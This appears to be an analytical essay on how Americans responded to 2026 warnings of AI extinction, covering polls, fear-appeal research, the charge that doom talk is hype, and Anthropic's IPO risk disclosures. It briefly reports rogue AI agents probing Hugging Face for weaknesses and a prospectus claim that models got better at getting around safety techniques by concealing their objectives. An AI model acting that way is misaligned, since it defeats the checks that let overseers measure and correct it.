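On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, made public his own estimate of the danger. By mid-September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all called for slower development of advanced AI, while President Trump dismissed the warnings. Several polling organisations then surveyed Americans, and their polls provide a rough natural test of how the public responds to warnings of extinction.

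The London firm Public First ran the earliest of these polls, questioning 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The share was 70% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among Trump voters. A few days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

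On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about human survival. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

The questions differed a good deal, as the next table shows. Its first row is a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters, which Kestin and Soares cite.

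| Poll | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, July 2023 | Whether "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war | 70% agreed |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
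| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Which is more worrying, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so | 52% people, 33% agents |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | The speed of AI's development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |

Plotting these figures on one graph would not show a meaningful trend. A person can agree that extinction deserves attention, as 70% did in 2023, while thinking it very unlikely. "Could potentially threaten" is a weaker claim than "destroy", so more people will agree with it. Even the 17% who chose "almost certain" are hard to interpret, because some may have meant that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, and others that there is almost certainly some risk of it.

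Two polls of Americans, taken two weeks apart in the same month, show how much the choice of answers matters. Public First offered two positions, that AI is good enough and development should pause, or that development should continue because of the benefits. The pause won by 48% to 31%. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Support for a pause was probably lower in the Quinnipiac poll because many people wanted something in between, which Public First had not offered.

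The one question Quinnipiac asked both before and after the warnings was whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm, which Quinnipiac described as little changed from March. The answers give no sign that the warnings made Americans more hostile to AI in general. Because the question was about daily life, fear of extinction could have grown without affecting the answers.

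Even a clear rise in fear would have had several possible causes. On 16 September, The Express Tribune also reported that OpenAI's "rogue agents" had probed the company Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before a major hack. Quinnipiac's pollsters mentioned recent warnings about rogue agents when introducing their results. People may have responded to what machines had done as much as to what Coxon or Hubinger said.

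### Did the warnings mobilise anyone?

These majorities may be compatible with the finding that extinction is the weakest theme. Trippenbach and colleagues reported in 2025 that around 60% of people in various polls already worried about losing control of AI, but they complained that this worry had little effect. When they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries that June, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health as a problem.

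The polls of September 2026 measured how worried people were after an interviewer raised the subject. They did not measure mobilisation, which would show up in, for example, what people name as the country's biggest problem without prompting, or in letters to Congress, donations and votes. The polls did find support for policies with drawbacks. In Quinnipiac's, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, though supporting a rule in a survey takes much less commitment than demanding it.

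Some other evidence favours the more concrete themes. In the AP-NORC poll, roughly eight in ten Americans called it very or extremely important for the government to protect workers, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. A truck driver from Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. They also report that data centres, which people can see being built near their homes, had become a prominent issue in major election races.

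The speakers also differed. Participants in the message test read unattributed sentences, whereas in September the public could hear from people who build the technology, one of whom had given up his job. About half of the Public First sample thought AI leaders sincerely believed their warnings that the technology could kill humanity, while 26% put the warnings down to marketing. A speaker who gives something up to issue a warning may well persuade people who would ignore the same words on a leaflet. Trippenbach and colleagues tested only the words, but in September people were responding to the words, the speakers and the news together, so both results can be right.

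### Why belief may not lead to action

In the 1950s, Günther Anders argued that people can believe in a catastrophe without acting on it because of a "Promethean gap" between what they can make and what they can imagine or feel. He thought a person can mourn one death and perhaps picture ten, but an airman can kill a hundred thousand people as easily as one, and no one's feelings increase in proportion. Anders called people in the nuclear age "inverted Utopians" because they had made something they could not imagine, while ordinary utopians imagine a world they cannot make.

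In 2026 the philosopher Sasha Mudd applied the idea to AI. It would explain how people can accept a warning of extinction and carry on as before. Search data from Trippenbach and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. Hardly anyone searched for "AI regulation" during three years of prominent warnings about extinction, but searches rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on deaths few enough to imagine, those of teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots.

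As a remedy, Anders urged people to have the courage to be afraid and to "frighten thy neighbour as thyself". Psychologists have tested that advice since the 1950s, mostly in studies of health. Their results suggest that fear helps but isn't enough on its own.

In a well-known 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students either a mild or a frightening booklet about tetanus. The frightening booklet made students more inclined to say they would get vaccinated, but no more likely to do it. About 28% of the students who also received a practical plan had the injection, compared with 3% of those who did not. The plan included a campus map marking the health centre and a request to work out when they could go. The plan did not work when students received it without any frightening material.

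In the 1990s the communication researcher Kim Witte turned such findings into a theory. According to the theory, people who feel threatened consider whether they can do anything about the danger. If they think they can, they try to reduce it; otherwise they try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. Unlike the claim that people always shy away from reminders of death, the theory predicts that a frightening message that fails on its own will work once a remedy accompanies it.

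The broadest review of the evidence, by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues in 2015, combined results from over 27,000 people. Fear appeals had a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. They worked better when they also told people how they could act effectively, and when they recommended a single action rather than a habit. The reviewers found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired.

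These studies mostly concern risks that a person can reduce alone, by getting an injection or giving up cigarettes. No individual can do anything comparable about superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty, and one more letter to a politician makes a treaty only very slightly more likely. On Witte's theory, readers who conclude that their own efforts are pointless would be the most tempted to stop thinking about the subject. In UBC's account of his research, Billet similarly says that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change.

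Some activists, however, act without hope. *Introduction—A Common Structure* describes a "Green Apocalypse" narrative that grew up around groups such as Extinction Rebellion, in which climate change causes humanity's downfall and nobody can save the world. Its followers still organise protests. They may be unusual people, as Trippenbach and colleagues suspect they themselves and others in AI safety are. Or belonging to a group may give them the sense of purpose that others get from a remedy.

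The obvious way to test Witte's claim on a wider audience would be to present the same warning of extinction with and without a demand that people think governments could meet, such as the safety standards that most Americans already support. If Witte is right, more people should sign a petition after seeing the version with the demand.

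## Who gains when the story is told this way?

About a quarter of Americans polled by Public First in September 2026 attributed AI leaders' warnings to marketing. Several writers have made the same charge at greater length. A company that tells people its product could kill everyone is also telling them that the product has extraordinary power, which is what the company is selling.

### Criti-hype

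Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, named the idea "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) defines it as criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype". Vinsel complained that many critics accept a company's claims about what its product can do and only change the ending from happy to horrible. He later discussed the idea in a Vice podcast episode, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*.

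Some companies sell software that they say can read people's emotions from their faces. In 2021 the American senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick dissidents out of a crowd with great accuracy. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its makers claim, gives two reasons why such warnings backfire. A ban on spotting dissidents would not help a job applicant whom the software had wrongly marked as dishonest. Calling the software very accurate also repeats the manufacturer's sales pitch, which may help the manufacturer win customers in other fields.

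The example works because the software is unreliable. If it could identify dissidents, the senator would have been right to warn about it, and any free advertising would have been a side effect. Critics therefore have to show that a product lacks the claimed power before they can dismiss a warning about it as criti-hype.

*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) classed language models with chess programs, as systems useful only for the task they were designed for. Models that write software and prove theorems no longer fit that class. But most of the warnings are about superintelligence, which nobody has built, so neither the sellers nor the critics can yet cite a finished product as evidence.

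### Five versions of the charge

*The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, makes the harshest accusation about who gains from these stories. Bender and Hanna looked at who had signed public statements about the dangers of AI and concluded that some signatories are truly worried, while for others the danger is "a splashy way to hype their power" (quoted in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*). They think such talk attracts investment for founders like Altman and Musk, and funding for research centres like Yudkowsky and Soares's institute.

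Bender and Hanna's slogan is "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster", by which they mean that nearly everyone who fears AI also considers its development good overall. This is true of Amodei and Altman, but only partly true of Yudkowsky and Soares, who hope for a safe superintelligence one day and want governments to ban all current attempts to build one.

Science writer Adam Becker has written in *The Atlantic* that those who predict destruction "serve the same interests" as those who expect AI to solve every problem. He calls many of the people predicting destruction grifters, but thinks the sincere ones help the industry too. His book *More Everything Forever* (2025) describes an "ideology of technological salvation". Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, sums up its programme as aligning the AI, averting the apocalypse and letting technology handle the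 rest. People who believe this still want somebody to build the AI, however much it frightens them.

Ball responded to the warnings that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026). He argues that the AI industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand. Journalists who accept the myth assume that the people who make the technology must know best how dangerous it is. Ball suspects that the makers now believe it too. He therefore wants critics to challenge the industry's framing of the question rather than argue about probabilities.

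The magazine *Prospect* overstated the industry's role when it introduced Ball's article by calling the danger "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Ball mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and Turing gave his own warning in 1951, when there was no AI industry.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the mildest claim, that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real. He is replying to Coxon, who had written that his own warning was "not a marketing stunt". Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI and need to believe they are paying for something extraordinary. Customers may reason that a machine powerful enough to end civilisation can also handle everyday tasks such as email.

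Serazio has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and they don't support the claim about customers. He found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for people starting businesses. Paid advertising mostly shows AI organising a book club or helping a child write a fan letter. One exception is Amazon's Super Bowl commercial, in which the actor Chris Hemsworth imagines his Alexa+ assistant killing him in several ways, but it makes fun of the fear rather than asking viewers to share it. If talk of doom does help to sell AI, it probably works better on investors than on households.

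The fifth version concerns regulators. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He thinks AI executives achieve the same result by talking about future catastrophes, because such talk makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies building these machines can control them.

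Rehak describes a related benefit. When people speak of an AI system as an agent that acts for itself, they pay less attention to the company that built or deployed it. A company whose software has "gone rogue" may seem less to blame than one whose software was defective.

| Writer | What the warnings bring | Who gains | Must the speaker be insincere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Hanna | Investment and research funding | Founders and research centres | Yes, in some cases |
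| Becker | Support for building AI in the right hands | The industry | No |
| Ball | Authority over the debate | People inside the industry | No |
| Serazio | A reputation for powerful products | Companies that need capital | No |
| Kayser-Bril | Weaker rules on present harms | AI companies | Largely |

A columnist in The Spectator's *No sacred cows* calls the alarm an "elite boondoggle" and includes computer scientists and failed politicians among those who profit. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* treats the companies' own warnings as a reason to take the technology away from them. Warnings are therefore a risky way for companies to advertise, because some of the audience may respond in the same way.

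### Deep hype

Most hype is short-lived because the product disappoints people and investors move on. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that interest in AGI has lasted much longer because its promoters place the goal in a distant and vaguely defined future. He calls this "deep hype". A narrow product such as insulin either works or fails, and a failure is hard to recover from. Nobody agrees on what AGI is, what it will be used for, when it will arrive or what it will be worth, so its promoters can change the promise without admitting that they have broken it.

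The arithmetic of investment helps them. Suppose investors think a company has a 2% chance of building AGI and being worth $50 trillion, and that it will otherwise be worth nothing. It is then worth

0.02 × $50 trillion = $1 trillion

to them today. If a disappointing year reduces the chance to 1%, the value halves, unless the promoters also persuade people that the prize is twice as large. No one can check the size of the prize. A story in which the technology transforms civilisation, for better or worse, is one way to make it look larger.

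Belsunces Gonçalves calls such stories "sociotechnical fictions", imagined futures that people treat almost as facts because they come from scientists and engineers. He says the danger of extinction is one of the uncertainties that sustain deep hype, since investors who fund AI safety can see a gamble as a moral duty.

Belsunces Gonçalves's argument explains how uncertainty could sustain investment, but it is theoretical and based on statements by people who promote AGI. It doesn't compare how much money vague and precise promises attract. It also fits Altman and Amodei badly. Both have given dates, and by 2026 their companies had paying customers, so investors were no longer buying only a promise about the distant future.

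### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic published its IPO prospectus on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes the prospectus's risk warnings as some of the most extreme in IPO history. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misused it or let it operate with great autonomy.

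Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 for Anthropic, or about 28%. SpaceX, which also competes in AI, had 38 pages out of more than 250, or about 15%. The comparison is rough because many of Anthropic's pages cover ordinary matters such as keeping staff, getting enough computing power and depending on a few large customers.

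American law requires companies to tell investors what could go wrong, and a company that leaves out a serious danger may later have to defend itself in court. The length of Anthropic's list of risks is therefore weak evidence of salesmanship. Parts of the list would also make poor advertising. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

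The founders' letter to shareholders is closer to a pitch. They write that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and that they founded Anthropic largely to help the world get the benefits and avoid the dangers. Ortutay observes that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is, in some ways, the company's main selling point. Warning about the danger makes the product seem powerful and the company seem careful, which gives frightened customers a reason to prefer the supplier that seems most worried.

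The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus did not deter investors. According to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November, raising $81.3 billion. The shares closed 17% higher on their first day of trading. That is about average for American share offerings since 1980, so the rise doesn't suggest that the warnings made the shares more attractive than usual.

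A company's share price is weak evidence of whether buyers believed its warnings. Suppose a share will be worth $200 if the company succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the chance of success is 40%. The share is worth $80. Suppose also that 15 points of the 60% chance of failure are a chance of human extinction. The share is still worth $80, because a buyer cannot lose more than the price of the share. If five of those 15 points came out of the chance of success instead, the share would be worth $70. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) calls weighing promise against peril a unique challenge for investors, but as investors they can ignore most of the peril. As Direct Message News puts it, "Nobody can buy out of the downside," but people who own no shares face it without the prospect of profit.

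Researchers could directly test whether talk of extinction attracts investment by giving professional investors the same prospectus with or without passages about it and asking what they would pay for the shares. There seems to be no published study of this kind, so the claim remains plausible but untested.

### From one sentence to a speech

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning in a speech to the European Parliament.

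Kayser-Bril treats von der Leyen's speech as proof that the industry's strategy worked. He points out that neither a 2021 Commission document nor a 2016 American one listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI. Seconds after repeating the warning, von der Leyen praised the voluntary rules that American companies had helped design. He says she pushed for a weaker AI Act a few months later.

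The head of the Commission quoted the sentence in the speech four months after it appeared on a non-profit's website, but that doesn't show that the sentence weakened the law. ChatGPT appeared between the 2021 document and the speech, and that alone could have changed what officials worried about. The AI Act that the European Union adopted in 2024 also added binding duties to the 2021 draft for makers of the most capable general-purpose models. If the companies had meant to escape regulation, those duties were an unwelcome result.

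Kayser-Bril infers the motive as well. He writes that executives may have agreed on the plan in a secret meeting, but more likely just saw that the story was useful. Historians know what the cigarette makers intended because lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of internal documents. There is one similar piece of evidence about AI. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to relax the AI Act, and had told them in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. This shows that the company resisted rules on its current products while its chief executive called for regulation in public, but not that he invented the danger for that purpose.

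### What the studies of policy found

Two academic papers are often useful in this argument, though neither measures an effect on regulation. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed research on existential risk from AI. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and found 233 entries, then removed duplicates and papers that didn't fit, leaving 81. At least two of the three authors read each one.

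Bareis and colleagues found that many of the academic papers in their sample define AI by comparing it with humans or by speculative properties such as consciousness. The papers often calculate probabilities and thresholds, which the researchers think makes guesses look precise. Hardly any of the papers consider who owns the technology, what infrastructure it needs or how governments might restrain it. The researchers concede that the sample leaves out many critics of the field, who seem to publish elsewhere.

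Bareis and colleagues also state that the story of catastrophic AI is already "materializing in policy decisions". They base this on a handful of examples in their introduction, and their review couldn't test it. The examples include von der Leyen's speech and the appointment of Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns of extinction, to chair a working group on the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. They also say Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. This is a strange example, because Andreessen treats calls for caution as the work of enemies in his manifesto.

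In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three texts: *The Problem*, published by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute; Andreessen's manifesto; and the research philosophy of DAIR, Gebru's institute, which studies AI's present harms. They asked what future each text describes, who is predicted to win or lose, how science is portrayed, and how much people can still change. They conclude that all three present the future as fixed unless people adopt the proposed remedy (a worldwide halt, free markets and community control, respectively), so the critics of the doom story share part of its form.

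Oldenburg and Papyshev then look for the same determinism in policies. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 computer operations. They take this as a sign that officials equate computing power with danger. Officials may also have chosen the threshold because computing power is easy to measure before anyone tests the model. Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, and leave that question to future research based on interviews.

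Oldenburg and Papyshev describe the European AI Act as a product of critical scholarship on present harms, whereas Kayser-Bril describes it as damaged by talk about future ones. Finding out who is right would require tracing particular clauses through drafts, meetings and lobbying records. In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that warnings of catastrophe distract ordinary readers from present harms, but nobody has run such a test on legislators.

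Farrell concluded from off-the-record conversations that prominent people in the Biden administration expected machines to start improving themselves soon, and that this was the main reason the United States cut off China's access to the most advanced chips. If he is right, belief in a turning point largely drove a policy that helped American AI companies by holding back their Chinese rivals, but cost American chip makers some of their sales. Readers can't check private conversations, however, and governments also have ordinary military reasons to deny a rival powerful computers.

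### People with nothing to sell

Many people who give these warnings do not own an AI company. Senator Bernie Sanders, a lifelong critic of big business, hosted a panel in 2026 called "The Existential Threat of AI". In the podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) treat this as a "descent into doomerism". They may think he has been taken in, but he does not sell AI models. The survey of researchers that Alexander cites found widespread concern about extinction, and most of the respondents had no company ties either.

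People who don't sell the technology can still gain from these accounts. Research centres need donors, authors sell books, and politicians may gain votes from an alarming issue. Sceptics such as Bender, Hanna and Becker also have books to sell. People who gain from a claim can still be right. Engineers who sold repairs for the Year 2000 problem profited from the alarm, and the faults they described were real.

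Some people have given up jobs or risked money to give their warnings. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic two months before the share sale. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected his refusal to cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later dropped the condition.

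These cases count against the claim that the warnings are a con, but they don't refute Serazio's version, because an honest person who resigns in protest may still convince investors that their former employer has something remarkable.

### What would tell advertising from sincere warning?

A statement that costs nothing is poor evidence of sincerity, because an advertiser would make it too. The value of a costly action can be put in numbers. Suppose that a speaker is as likely to be sincere as to be advertising, and that 10% of sincere speakers would resign over the danger but only 1% of advertisers would. If the speaker resigns, the chance of sincerity is

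0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

If the speaker stays, the probability that they are sincere is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%. Resigning is therefore strong evidence of sincerity, but staying is hardly any evidence against it, since most sincere people keep their jobs too. Some stay because they think a less careful person would replace them, which may be correct but is also a convenient belief for anyone who is well paid.

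Companies can make sacrifices too. Kayser-Bril notes that in March 2023 several executives signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and that none of them paused. Musk, who signed, was setting up a new AI company that same month. A company might reasonably refuse to pause alone, but starting a new one is harder to reconcile with the letter.

Anthropic has a mixed record. It refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and according to Nolan the company warned investors that the dispute could drive away customers. This is good evidence that Anthropic is willing to lose money over some of its principles. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because the dispute was not about that.

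Support for binding rules is a better test, though some rules favor the companies that support them. A $20 million safety audit would take 0.1% of a year's revenue from a company that earns $20 billion, but would ruin a start-up that earns $10 million. The large company might support requiring the audit because it would keep competitors out. Support is more informative when the rule would cost the supporter at least as much as it costs rivals.

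California came close to enacting an AI safety law in 2024. SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft, would have required safety testing and made developers liable for certain catastrophic harms. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the largest companies and spared small ones. OpenAI opposed it, although Altman had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI the year before. Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

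OpenAI said it preferred federal rules to a separate law in each state. That is a respectable reason, and any company that gives it can be tested again when a federal bill appears. The strongest evidence would come from comparing what executives say in public with what they tell their lobbyists, boards and engineers. Bender and Hanna are right about them if they describe the danger to legislators and dismiss it in private. If executives are as worried in private as they are in their speeches, the charge of a con fails. Only an experiment on investors could then show whether the warnings also work as advertising.
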